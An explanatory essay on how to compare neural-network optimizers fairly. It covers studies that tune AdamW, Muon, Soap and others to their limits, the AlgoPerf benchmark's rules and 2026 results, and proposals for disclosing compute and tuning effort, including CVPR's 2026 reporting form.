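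The optimizers also weren't tuned to their limits. AdamW had a full search of about 20 runs at 20 tokens per parameter, while Muon had one or two runs in each row and Soap had one. The extrapolated settings may have caused Soap's poor result in the first row.

These speedups are measured in tokens, but matrix-based optimizers need more compute per token. Wen and colleagues say this overhead is under 10% with a good implementation. A 1.1× speedup would disappear if the overhead were 10%, but almost all of it would remain if the overhead were 1%.

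Wen and colleagues also fitted a formula to the losses of AdamW and Muon, which predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence, because the predicted gap of about 0.002 is smaller than the formula's typical errors, which are 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) instead reports that Muon's speedup over AdamW stays at 1.4× up to 1.4 billion parameters.

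### Why comparisons before the end of training mislead

Tuning to the limit requires full-length runs, because the ranking of optimizers can change near the end. Researchers usually raise the learning rate during warmup and then lower it, often almost to zero. While the rate is high, noise in the gradients keeps pushing the weights back and forth, which keeps the loss higher. As the rate falls, the weights settle and the loss drops. The loss drops more for an optimizer whose weights were moving around more, so that optimizer can be behind for most of the run and still finish ahead.

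Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times during this decay. Changing a single hyperparameter can have a similar effect. In one of their experiments, a different weight decay made the loss fall faster at first, but the improvement then stalled.

For the same reason, the midpoint of a long run doesn't show how a run half as long would end. The shorter run would have finished lowering its learning rate by then, while the longer run's rate is still high. Wen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the 2× speedup that the developers of the Kimi language models claimed for Muon. One of the Kimi developers' comparisons used models whose learning rates had not fully decayed, and their AdamW baseline also had a low learning rate. The developers of another optimizer, SPlus, claimed a 2× speedup from tests with a constant learning rate, which include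 no decay.

This makes ceilings expensive to measure, because researchers can't safely save compute by stopping poor trials early.

### A second careful study with a different ranking

The same month Wen and colleagues first published their results, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reported a similar study in which different optimizers performed best. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. For each optimizer, model size and batch size, they tuned extensively on runs of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, then generally kept those settings for longer runs, though they retuned their smallest model for a run eight times as long.

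At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS were well ahead of the other optimizers, including Muon. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, slower running average of the gradients, so older gradients count for more. MARS adds a correction that reduces the noise in the gradients.

The studies' first-place results are compatible, because Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, but their results for MARS and Muon conflict. On their 520-million-parameter model, Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat MARS at 20 tokens per parameter, with a loss of 3.073 against 3.101. They also found that Soap's advantage over AdamW grew with more data, whereas Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW overtook Soap in longer runs.

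| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size on the smallest models | at least 400,000 tokens | 16,000 to 262,000 tokens |
| Batch size on the largest models | about 1 million tokens | about 1 million tokens |
| Learning rates on medium-sized models | 0.004 to 0.008 (520 million parameters) | 0.001 to 0.002 (720 million parameters) |
| Best optimizers | Muon, Soap, Kron | AdEMAMix, MARS |

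Wen and colleagues think that differences in batch size explain much of the disagreement, and that these differences reflect the hardware. They used 128 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to about 12 H100s (a powerful Nvidia GPU), and needed large batches to make full use of them. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used mostly one to eight H100s, for which smaller batches may work better. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so optimizers that reduce noise, such as MARS and AdEMAMix, should have an advantage when batches are small.

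But the results for MARS don't fit this explanation. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. It was second only to AdEMAMix with batches of 262,000 tokens, and again on the largest model, where the batches were as large as Wen and colleagues' batches.

Differences in the learning rates are a better explanation. Wen and colleagues note that Semenov and colleagues carried over the rates for their largest model from smaller ones, and didn't retune them for some optimizers. Semenov and colleagues' own data support this criticism. When they tried five learning rates on a small model, Soap and their preferred version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest of the five, so an even higher rate might have improved both optimizers' results.

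The studies also used different versions of Muon. Semenov and colleagues found that the original, which doesn't apply weight decay to the matrices inside the network, did much worse than D-Muon, which does. Wen and colleagues applied weight decay too, and they say that tuning a separate learning rate for the parts of the model that Muon leaves to AdamW improved the results.

### Objections to comparing ceilings

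Few groups have the compute for studies like these. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 160 tokens per parameter takes roughly 1,000 GPU-hours on H100s. A single pass of coordinate descent for one optimizer needs about 20 such runs, or 20,000 GPU-hours. Even Wen and colleagues had to extrapolate at that size, and the company with $10 million to spend will probably train something much larger. Nobody can tune a run that large to its limit, because each trial would take as much compute as the run itself.

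Defenders of this view can reply that only a few groups need to do the tuning. Both teams published their code and best settings, so other researchers can start from a well-tuned AdamW without repeating the search. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, Semenov and colleagues' study would have cost about $60,000, which is very little if the results improve even one large training run. But published settings help established optimizers more than new ones.

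Another objection is that the limit depends on the search space. Coordinate descent can miss settings that help only when two hyperparameters change together, and some choices never enter the search. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data. Wen and colleagues found that this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below 500 million parameters. Soap's developers used several settings from popular training software and reported that Soap beat AdamW. When Semenov and colleagues removed an extra penalty term from the loss, raised the weight decay and let the learning rate fall further, AdamW beat Soap.

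A method's limit can also rise when someone invents a better way to train. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup over AdamW rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. The 2025 study could not have found this by tuning Muon for longer, because its search varied the amount of weight decay but never replaced it with another rule. Hyperball also improves AdamW, so the baseline's limit has risen too.

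The best reply is that adding options to a search space can improve the best achievable result but never worsen it, so anyone can correct a published result by finding better settings. Researchers can also agree on a minimum that every search should cover. *Navigating LLM Valley* lists nine items that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, including some that are easy to forget, such as which weights to exempt from weight decay. But the gap between two methods can still shrink or grow. Better tuning of AdamW reduced Muon's lead, and Hyperball increased it again.

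A harder objection is that two careful teams disagree on whether Muon beats MARS, so a company might wonder what it would gain from a third study. But the two studies agree on a lot. Both found that weight decay is essential, that the learning rate should fall to a small value by the end, and that MARS can beat AdamW. A third study could also test why they disagree, for example by rerunning Muon and MARS on Semenov and colleagues' 720-million-parameter model with learning rates up to 0.008.

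Still, the best result an optimizer can reach depends on the training conditions. In the 2025 study, Muon was best at 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron matched or beat it at 160. The learning rate alone can also decide a ranking. On the smallest model with 320 tokens per parameter, NAdamW scored 3.200, while Muon scored 3.202 with a learning rate of 0.008 and 3.192 with 0.004. A company planning a large run should therefore use these studies to choose two or three candidates, then tune them on its own data, batch size and hardware.

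## The view that tuning effort is part of the method

Running AdamW requires choosing a learning rate, a weight decay and several other values, and the result depends on those choices. Some researchers conclude that a benchmark should score an optimizer together with the procedure for choosing its settings, under a fixed tuning budget. An optimizer that performs excellently at its best settings then scores badly if a typical search within the budget doesn't get close to that performance.

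*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) builds this view into its definition of an optimizer, which consists of an update rule and a probability distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters. The same rule with a different distribution counts as a different optimizer. For example, Adam's inventors advised that two of its hyperparameters, β₁ and β₂, should be close to 1. The paper expresses this advice as the distribution β = 1 − 10^*c*, with *c* drawn uniformly between −5 and −1, so that half of all draws are above 0.999.

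The distribution has to be the same for every task, because otherwise the people running the benchmark could build their knowledge of each task into it. Existing optimizers didn't come with such distributions, so S and colleagues made their own. They searched wide ranges on each task, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to each hyperparameter. They then compared the optimizers on nine small tasks, such as classifying images and predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, using the expected best-of-*n* score at each budget.

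They tested two versions of Adam, one that tuned only the learning rate and left the other three hyperparameters at their defaults, and one that tuned all four. On every classification task, the first version had the higher average score up to a budget of 16 trials. With more trials, the full version overtook it on three of those tasks, but the unluckiest quarter of its searches still scored far lower. Across all nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was most likely to give the best result, even at large budgets. Versions of stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer that uses one learning rate for every weight, were about 20% worse at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones.

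Dami Choi's group had argued that the full version should never lose, because it can copy the simpler one by setting three hyperparameters to their defaults. That is true with unlimited trials, and Choi's group found it was already true in experiments they considered realistic. S and colleagues reply that Choi's group chose a separate search space for each task, which assumes that users already know roughly where the good settings are, though users with a new kind of problem usually don't.

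Their own procedure has a similar weakness. They fitted the distributions to runs on largely the same tasks as the comparison, and they left those runs out of the budget because other people can reuse the distributions. A "one-trial" result therefore depends on many earlier runs.

### How AlgoPerf works

Dahl and colleagues arrived at the same view with larger models. In one experiment they drew 100 AdamW settings from each of two search spaces, a broad one and a narrow one inside it, and simulated searches of 20 trials. The narrow space gave better results on all eight of their tasks. On one image classification task, the typical error was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one. Both spaces looked reasonable beforehand, so a researcher could easily weaken a baseline this much by accident.

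They also found that the goal of tuning affects comparisons between optimizers. AdamW trained another image classifier to a median error of 22.6% in 233,333 steps, and to 22.7% in 186,666. A researcher who wants the lowest possible error will publish the longer run. If a new optimizer then reaches 22.6% in 186,666 steps, it looks 25% faster, although AdamW came within 0.1 percentage points of that error in the same number of steps.

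AlgoPerf, the benchmark they built with the industry group MLCommons, therefore sets everyone the same goal of reaching a target score as quickly as possible. Each task, or workload, has a dataset, a model, a target score and a time limit. The original eight workloads covered predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images, recognizing speech, predicting the properties of molecules and translating text. The 2026 version adds language modelling.

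Every entry runs on the same hardware, originally eight Nvidia V100 GPUs and now four A100s. The organizers measure elapsed time instead of counting steps, because entrants can decide how much work a step does. Entrants supply the update rule and can control the order of the training data and the strength of any regularization (measures against overfitting) already built into the model, but they can't change the model itself. Only the batch size may differ between workloads, and the rules forbid code that recognizes a workload and looks up good settings for it.

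To set the targets, Dahl and colleagues gave four standard optimizers 200 trials each on every workload, and each trial could use three quarters of the time limit. They reran the best setting 20 times and used the median result. The targets are therefore close to the best that standard methods can do, but entrants have to reach them with far less tuning.

Entrants can compete under one of two sets of rules. Under external tuning, they provide one search space, or one short list of settings, for all the workloads. The organizers run a few trials on each workload and count only the one that reaches the target fastest. They repeat this search five times and take the median, which estimates what a typical user with several machines could expect. The 2023 rules allowed 20 trials per search, but the first competition allowed five.

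Under self-tuning, each entry gets one run per workload, and any time it spends trying out settings counts towards its result. To compensate, the time limit is longer than under external tuning (three times as long in the first competition and 1.5 times in 2026). Most entrants just choose one setting for all workloads.

The overall score comes from a performance profile. Let *r* be an entry's time on a workload divided by the fastest entry's time. The profile ρ(τ) is the share of workloads on which the entry reaches the target with *r* at most τ. The score is the area under this curve from τ = 1 to τ = 4, divided by 3 so that the maximum is 1:

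score = (1/3) ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ.

A workload counts towards the profile from τ = *r* onwards, so it adds 4 − *r* to the area. The score is therefore the average over all workloads of (4 − *r*)/3, where a missed target, or a time more than four times the fastest, counts as zero. Here is a small example with two entries, A and B:

| Workload | A's time | B's time | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
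| 1 | 10 hours | 16 hours | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20 hours | 26 hours | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | target missed | 30 hours | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score | | | 0.67 | 0.90 |

A is faster on both of the workloads it completes, but B scores much higher overall. B loses only a fifth of the credit on the first workload for being 60% slower, while A loses all the credit on the third because it misses the target. If A had reached that target in 15 hours, its score would have been 1.0 and B's would have dropped to 0.79 with no change in B's times.

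The search space also has a large effect on these scores. With 20 trials, Dahl and colleagues' NAdamW baseline scored 0.60 when they fixed its momentum (how slowly its running average forgets old gradients) and 0.85 when they searched over it. AdamW scored 0.60 either way, so searching over one extra hyperparameter turned a tie into a clear win for NAdamW. Two older momentum methods scored zero with ordinary search spaces, although with 200 trials they had produced the best result on three of the eight workloads.

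### The first competition

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer like Muon, won under external tuning. It trained models about 28% faster on average than a NAdamW baseline. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight workloads but reached the target on seven.

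Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning. It evaluates a running average of the weights instead of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. It was about 8% faster than the self-tuning baseline, which no other entry beat. Search time counts under these rules, so a search has to save more training time than it uses. One team ran three NAdamW settings in sequence and took nearly twice as long as the baseline on average.

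The competition also gives a rough idea of how much tuning is worth. On the seven workloads that both winners completed, Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster than the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW, but it used five trials per workload instead of one. Part of that 24% comes from the difference between the two optimizers, so the benefit of the extra trials alone is unclear. With no tuning, the self-tuning winner was still about 10% faster than the NAdamW baseline, which used five trials, on the seven workloads that those two completed.

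### The 2026 results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* covers 13 self-tuning entries on nine workloads. Several optimizers had more than one entry, often because people had written them in both PyTorch and JAX, the two software frameworks that AlgoPerf supports. These are some of the results:

| Place | Entry | Score | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 6 |
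| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.519 | 6 |
| 4 | NAdamW baseline (JAX) | 0.451 | 5 |
| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (JAX) | 0.441 | 5 |
| 6 | Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 4 |
| 10 | Muon (JAX) | 0.285 | 3 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 0.246 | 3 |
| 13 | DiLoCo (JAX) | 0.130 | 2 |

The best Muon entry was the fastest of all 13 on two workloads, predicting clicks and predicting the properties of molecules, but it missed five targets. No entry reached the target for ResNet-50, an image classifier.

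The second-placed entry used AdEMAMix, which phases in a slow running average of the gradients so that it doesn't disrupt early training. This entry phased it in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average hardly came into use and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. The entry that phased in the slow average over 60% of each run came twelfth.

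The leaderboard suggests that well-tuned AdamW is hard to beat when one setting has to work everywhere, although the names alone could suggest that AdEMAMix is an excellent general-purpose optimizer. The slow average did help with language modelling, where the twelfth-placed entry reached the target in 27% of the time limit and the second-placed one took 38%. This fits Semenov and colleagues' good results with AdEMAMix on language models. These results are also a problem for the view that a method and its tuning are one object, because a leaderboard that scores them together can't show which of the two was responsible for the score.

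### One setting for everything, or one for each workload

Dahl and colleagues had already tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers to measure the loss from using a single setting across workloads. Every setting was at least 17% worse on some workload than the best setting for that workload. The 2026 paper repeats the exercise with newer optimizers, running 100 settings each of NAdamW, Muon, AdEMAMix and DiLoCo on all nine workloads.

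They scored each run by dividing a time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, so a run that needed half the limit scored 2. If a run missed the target, they extended its curve to estimate when it would have got there, and gave it zero if that was more than twice the limit. Retention is the highest average score that any single setting achieved across all nine workloads, divided by the average score from choosing the best setting for each workload separately. They counted a setting as a failure if its average score was 0.20 or less.

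| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single setting | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.786 | 0.583 |
| Best setting per workload | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.279 | 1.403 |
| Retention | 65.5% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 41.5% |
| Failure rate | 70% | 71% | 1% | 85% |

NAdamW beats Muon by about 7% when each optimizer uses one setting for every task, but Muon wins by about 31% when both are tuned separately for each task. Both results come from the same runs, so which optimizer is better depends on whether the user will tune for each task. The 7% gap is small enough that trying another 100 settings might reverse it, but the 31% gap is harder to dismiss.

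Retention can mislead people choosing an optimizer unless they also look at the two scores it compares. Muon's retention is low mainly because it scores so high with separate tuning, and its best single setting is still nearly as good as NAdamW's. DiLoCo has higher retention than Muon but scores lower both with and without separate tuning.

The single settings also took a lot of tuning to find. Each was the best of 100 on these same nine workloads, and most of the others were bad. A NAdamW setting picked at random from the search space would have a 70% chance of failing.

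DiLoCo seems to be the exception, since only one of its 100 settings failed. It takes between 50 and 150 ordinary AdamW steps, then treats the total change in the weights as one large gradient for a step of Nesterov momentum. This second optimizer has its own learning rate and momentum. Yet DiLoCo had the highest expected score of the four for budgets of up to five trials, before NAdamW and Muon overtook it, so a method with more parts isn't necessarily harder to tune.

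However, much of DiLoCo's advantage probably comes from its search space. Its main learning rate could vary only by a factor of about three, from 0.0003 to 0.001, while NAdamW's could vary by a factor of 500. The study also fixed the momentum of DiLoCo's inner AdamW but searched over NAdamW's. With an equally narrow range around good values, NAdamW would presumably have failed much less often. Supporters of this view can reply that the narrow range is part of the method, and that users benefit from it no matter who found it. In that case, the gap between 1% and 70% reflects the difference in search spaces as much as the difference in optimizers.

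The same caution applies to the paper's suggestion that methods with more hyperparameters are harmed more by a finite budget. Its results list three hyperparameters for NAdamW and five for Muon, but its search space descriptions list seven and nine. Muon's 71% failure rate is also weak evidence about outcomes for people who follow Jordan and colleagues' advice to start from a tuned AdamW and adjust only Muon's learning rate.

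DiLoCo came last on the leaderboard despite its low failure rate. A method that makes slow but steady progress rarely counts as a failure in the tuning study, but it gets no credit on AlgoPerf if it doesn't reach the target in time.

### Near misses

This all-or-nothing rule can change the rankings. In the first competition, only an entry called Generalized Adam reached the ResNet-50 target reliably. Three others, including Distributed Shampoo, reached it in at least one of their five repeats and fell just short in the rest, so they got no credit. Without that workload, Generalized Adam would have dropped from third place to sixth.

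Making every 2026 target 10% easier changes the order much more. The version of AdEMAMix that uses its slow average rises from twelfth place to second, and the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW rises from fifth to first. The version of AdEMAMix that is effectively AdamW falls from second to seventh. With targets 12% easier, Muon's PyTorch entry comes first. The official leaderboard could be quite misleading for people who would accept a slightly worse model.

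But the 10% relaxation shortens training much more on some workloads than on others. The NAdamW baseline reached the easier click-prediction target in about 5% of the time it needed for the original one, compared with about 75% for language modelling. The relaxed leaderboard therefore partly measures speed at the very start of training, which few users care about.

It's hard to do without targets. Training curves can cross, so which run is faster depends on when training is considered finished. Average speedup penalizes missed targets less severely, but the penalty can be too small. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated it as if every entry that missed a target had reached it just after the time limit. An optimizer called CASPR Adaptive then came third, although it had received credit on only four of the eight workloads. A reasonable compromise would be to publish scores at several targets for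 each workload, spaced so that each step from one to the next is about equally difficult.

### Code quality

Scores based on elapsed time depend on how well an optimizer is coded as well as on the algorithm. In the standard multi-GPU version of Muon, every GPU repeats the same matrix calculations. The PyTorch entry divided the matrices among the GPUs instead, which raised its score from 0.383 to 0.423 with the same hyperparameters. Slow code also delays users, so a practical benchmark has reason to count it. But a new optimizer may then lose to an old one just because fewer engineers have worked on its code.

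For Muon, hyperparameters mattered more than code. The PyTorch entry scored 0.139 higher than the JAX entry. Switching to PyTorch added 0.012, dividing up the matrices added 0.017, and better hyperparameters added 0.109. These shares depend on the order of the changes, since the faster code added 0.040 once the better hyperparameters were in place.

The choice of framework is harder to defend as part of the method. Before the first competition, the organizers worked to make the PyTorch and JAX versions of each workload equally fast, and reduced the differences in total running time to 12% or less. In 2026 the gaps were much larger. A training step of Schedule-Free AdamW on one speech recognition model was more than five times as fast in PyTorch as in JAX, partly because the organizers had turned off a faster JAX routine that calculated gradients incorrectly. On ResNet-50, a step took more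 than twice as long in PyTorch as in JAX, and the cause is still unknown. The two versions of Schedule-Free AdamW reached different sets of targets, which the paper attributes to the frameworks. Comparisons between a PyTorch entry and a JAX entry are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons within one framework.

Counting training steps instead of time removes some of this effect and moves no entry by more than one place. The check is partial because entries that ran out of time still count as having missed the target.

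### Tuning before the deadline

AlgoPerf counts only the tuning that happens during the benchmark. Entrants can use as much compute as they like beforehand, and the rules explicitly allow them to submit a single setting found through a large search. The Distributed Shampoo team entered the first competition with a list of five settings it had chosen in advance. In 2026, the AdEMAMix entry used settings from the tuning study, which were based on 900 runs on the benchmark's own workloads. It still did badly, placing twelfth, which suggests that extensive tuning beforehand can't always make up for a method's need for different settings on different tasks.

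Dahl and colleagues accept that nobody can measure all the effort that goes into developing a method. A researcher could try a thousand ideas and publish the one that happened to work "without much tuning". They argue that this doesn't matter if the method also works on new problems, because the developers do the search once and every later user benefits.

A benchmark can test whether the method works on new problems. After the entries to the first competition were final, the organizers randomly drew extra workloads from a set of variants, with changes such as a different activation function (the operation a network applies between its layers). An entry that failed on a variant also lost its credit for the original workload. Without the variants, only two entries would have swapped places in the external-tuning ranking, so the leading entries probably hadn't overfitted badly to the original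 workloads.

Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the variants because they took too much compute. Scoring one external-tuning entry took about 3,500 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. Semenov and colleagues used about as many for their whole study, though on newer GPUs. The 2026 scores come only from the nine standard workloads, which entrants could practise on beforehand. For a user with a different kind of task, those scores are probably somewhat too optimistic, especially for the entrants who practised most.

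## The view that compute should be disclosed

AlgoPerf's organizers can enforce a tuning budget because they run every entry themselves. Most comparisons appear in ordinary papers, whose authors run the experiments on their own machines, and nobody can check that a group with 500 GPUs stopped after 20 trials. Some researchers therefore ask only that authors disclose how much compute went into each result, so that readers can decide how much of the improvement to believe and whether they could afford the method.

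Dodge and colleagues proposed a reporting checklist in 2019, in the paper that introduced the expected best-of-*n* score. Five of its ten items apply to any experiment: the hardware, the average running time of each method, how the authors split their data, the validation score behind each test score, and a link to the code. The other five apply to hyperparameter searches: the range searched for each hyperparameter, the best settings found, the number of trials, how the authors picked settings to try and chose among them, and the expected best-of-*n* score or a similar summary.

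Dodge and colleagues then checked 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. None reported every item. About three quarters gave at least some of their best hyperparameters, but at most a tenth gave the search ranges, and at most a tenth gave the number of trials. So readers could often rerun the winning model but could rarely tell how much searching it took to find it.

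Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good, and a trial of either is equally likely to score anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80. Researchers run 100 trials of the new method and 5 of the baseline, then report the best score from each. On average they will report 0.799 against 0.783, an improvement of 0.016 that comes entirely from the extra trials. Readers can't detect this if they know only that the researchers used eight GPUs. If they know both trial counts, they will suspect it, and if they have all 105 scores, they can estimate that the new method's expected best score after five trials is also about 0.783.

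### What papers disclose now

Everyone who submits a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has to complete a checklist. One question is whether the paper gives enough information about hardware, memory and running time for someone to reproduce each experiment. According to the guidelines, authors should state the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs. Another question covers hyperparameters and how the authors chose them, but no question covers how many trials they ran for each method.

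The answers vary a lot. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, has a "yes" and one sentence referring readers to Section 4.2. *IADR* (2026), a paper on simulating how curved boundaries move, lists the hours per run for its own method and for everything trained for comparison. These runs add up to about 284 GPU-hours. The whole project, including architecture searches, baseline tuning and failed runs, took over 2,900.

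This disclosure is much better than most, but it omits how the roughly 2,600 GPU-hours outside the listed runs were used. Those hours would be enough for about 160 more runs of IADR, at 16 hours each, or 40 more runs of FNO, a baseline that took 65 hours per run. Split equally, they would allow about 80 extra runs of IADR and 20 of FNO. The total is the same in all three cases, so a reader can't use it to judge whether the baseline had a fair chance.

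Some authors can't disclose this much. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), a paper on automated search for new models, cites policy restrictions and gives only orders of magnitude, such as "thousands" of GPU-hours for a complete search involving language model pretraining. Readers can tell from this that they couldn't repeat the search on one GPU over a weekend. But "thousands" could mean 1,000 or 9,000, which is too vague for comparing the tuning of two methods. The figure does cover the whole search, including its evaluations, whereas many papers count only the final run.

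*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) measured disclosure in 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Of these, 49.6% named a GPU model, and 38.5% gave both the model and the number of GPUs. These percentages understate how willing authors are to disclose, because some papers don't use GPUs.

However, readers can't work out the compute from the hardware alone, because eight GPUs could have run for an afternoon or three months. A GPU count also doesn't show how the authors divided the compute between their own method and the baselines.

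### The CVPR form

The organizers of CVPR (2026), one of the largest computer vision conferences, tried to get better data by making disclosure compulsory. Everyone who submitted a paper had to hand in a Compute Reporting Form, though most of the form was optional:

| Section | What authors report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type and number of processors, memory, storage, cloud or local machines | Mandatory |
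| 2 | Scores of the new method and its strongest baseline, and compute for the new method | Optional |
| 3 | Compute for the whole project, including searches and failed runs | Optional |
| 4 | Anonymized logs of the training runs | Optional |
| 5 | Confirmation that the information is accurate | Mandatory |

CVPR required authors to submit a form but not to disclose their compute. The mandatory sections take about five minutes, and authors could opt out of reporting any data by explaining why in a comments box. CVPR accepted reasons such as lack of time, company secrecy, competition and institutional policy.

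One completed form is public because it accompanies a workshop paper. The author listed a single A100 GPU on a shared cluster and left every field for scores and compute hours blank. This satisfied the rules, but readers can't tell from the form whether the work took ten GPU-hours or ten thousand.

The optional sections don't cover baselines properly either. CVPR's guidelines describe Section 2 as the compute for training and evaluating the final model "versus your strongest baseline", but the form has fields only for the baseline's name and score, not its compute. Section 3 has a line for the hours spent on hyperparameter search and the number of configurations tested, but only as totals for the whole project. An entry of 120 configurations could mean 60 for each of two methods, or 119 for the new method and one for the baseline.

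#### Awards for efficiency

CVPR offered awards to encourage people to fill in the optional sections. Authors who completed Sections 1 to 3 could win a badge or a "gold star" for efficiency, and those who also submitted good logs could be named a Compute Transparency Champion. DECaDE (2026), a research centre at the University of Surrey, won the Champion award for the paper TokenTrace, and PolyU's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026) lists a second winning team.

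The efficiency awards relied partly on the compute used per percentage point of improvement over the baseline. In CVPR's example, a new image generator takes 1,000 hours and lowers an error measure from 4.85 to 2.01, an improvement of 58.55%. The ratio is therefore 1,000/58.55, or about 17 hours per point.

This ratio favours weak baselines. If the authors had tuned the baseline until its error fell to 3.00, their improvement would have been only 33% and the ratio would have risen to about 30 hours per point, so more careful work would have made their method look less efficient. The ratio excludes the hours spent tuning either method, so authors can also tune the new method extensively without making it look less efficient.

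The size of an improvement also depends on the metric. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% is a 1.1% improvement, but the same result is a 10% improvement when measured as a drop in error rate from 10% to 9%. CVPR compared papers only within similar tasks, and its committee could use other criteria, so it may have caught some of these problems. But it would have struggled to spot a poorly tuned baseline, because it hadn't asked how much tuning the baseline got.

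#### Who can see the data

Reviewers and area chairs, the people who assess the papers, never see the forms. According to CVPR, a separate committee handles the data, publishes only aggregated results, and deletes the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. (A later clarification adds that the program chairs, who oversee the selection of papers, can see the data too.)

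There are good reasons for keeping the figures private. If reviewers saw them, they might mark down a small group for running too few experiments or a large one for being wasteful, and authors would have an incentive to misreport. But privacy also means the form doesn't do what Dodge and colleagues wanted, because someone deciding whether to believe a CVPR paper can't look up its compute unless the authors also put it in the paper.

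CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* require every submitted paper to include a statement on the use of language models and other generative AI, and the organizers will reject papers without one before review. A statement of how many trials each method received would be about as short.

### More GPUs, more accepted papers

CVPR 2026 received 16,092 submissions and accepted about a quarter of them, according to CVPR's *Technical Program* (2026). In its conference booklet (2026), CVPR promised to share highlights from the compute data at the June meeting and a full report later. It released the report on October 28.

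In its article on the June meeting, *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026), the AI news service Machine Heart gives an average of 4 GPUs per researcher and 40 GB of memory per project. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (mlhonk, 2026), an attendee's newsletter, reports that acceptance "correlated strongly" with a higher GPU count, but doesn't give the size of the correlation or the share of authors who opted out.

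An average of 4 GPUs could also be misleading. If twenty groups have one GPU each and another has 64, the average is 4, but almost every group has only one. Still, the average gives a sense of scale. Four GPUs running continuously for 30 days provide 2,880 GPU-hours, about the same as the entire IADR project. Pincha and colleagues calculated that tuning a single model on all of The Well could take up to 4,080 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on four GPUs, and few groups with four GPUs will spend that long on a baseline.

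mlhonk thinks the correlation would arise because groups with more GPUs run more experiments and so have a better chance of finding something that works. If so, their papers really are better, and the reviewers are right to accept them.

The same advantage can get papers accepted without better ideas. Suppose two groups have equally good methods, each trial is equally likely to score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, and the published baseline is 0.79. A group that runs 4 trials can expect a best score of 0.78, while a group that runs 32 can expect 0.797. Only the second group is likely to be able to claim a new record.

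There are other possible explanations. Groups with many GPUs often have experienced supervisors, more engineers and better data, any of which could help a paper. Popular topics such as video generation may need more GPUs than unpopular ones. Reviewers may be more impressed by large experiments. Past success also brings in money for hardware, so success could be partly a cause of having more GPUs.

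These explanations have different implications for policy. In its clarification, CVPR said that a strong relationship between compute and acceptance could support initiatives such as government programmes that give more compute to poorer institutions. If heavy GPU use mainly indicates that a paper had experienced supervisors, these programmes will help less than the correlation suggests. If reviewers are rewarding extra tuning, requiring authors to tune their baselines would be cheaper than providing more compute. Comparing papers on the same topic from the same institution would rule out some explanations, as would asking how many trials each method got.

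The correlation also has exceptions. Leiphone's *CVPR 开幕式* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's report on the opening ceremony, describes a team led by undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology that won an honourable mention for best student paper using old Titan graphics cards. Their method edits images without additional training, so they chose a problem for which compute mattered less. One team is weak evidence about 16,092 submissions, but its success suggests that choosing such problems is a sensible strategy for groups with few GPUs.

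*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reaches a less discouraging conclusion, given in its title, about published language-processing papers. This is consistent with the CVPR finding, because a paper accepted despite using little compute probably had other strengths. Compute should therefore predict success less well among published papers than among all submissions.

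### How far to trust the numbers

Disclosed compute is usually an estimate. CVPR suggested that authors base it on cloud bills, cluster logs or experiment records, or multiply training time by the number of GPUs. Multiplying is the easiest method and probably the least accurate for a whole project, because people forget failed runs. For IADR, counting only the final runs would have understated the total by a factor of ten. Authors who used several kinds of GPU could report only the most common kind.

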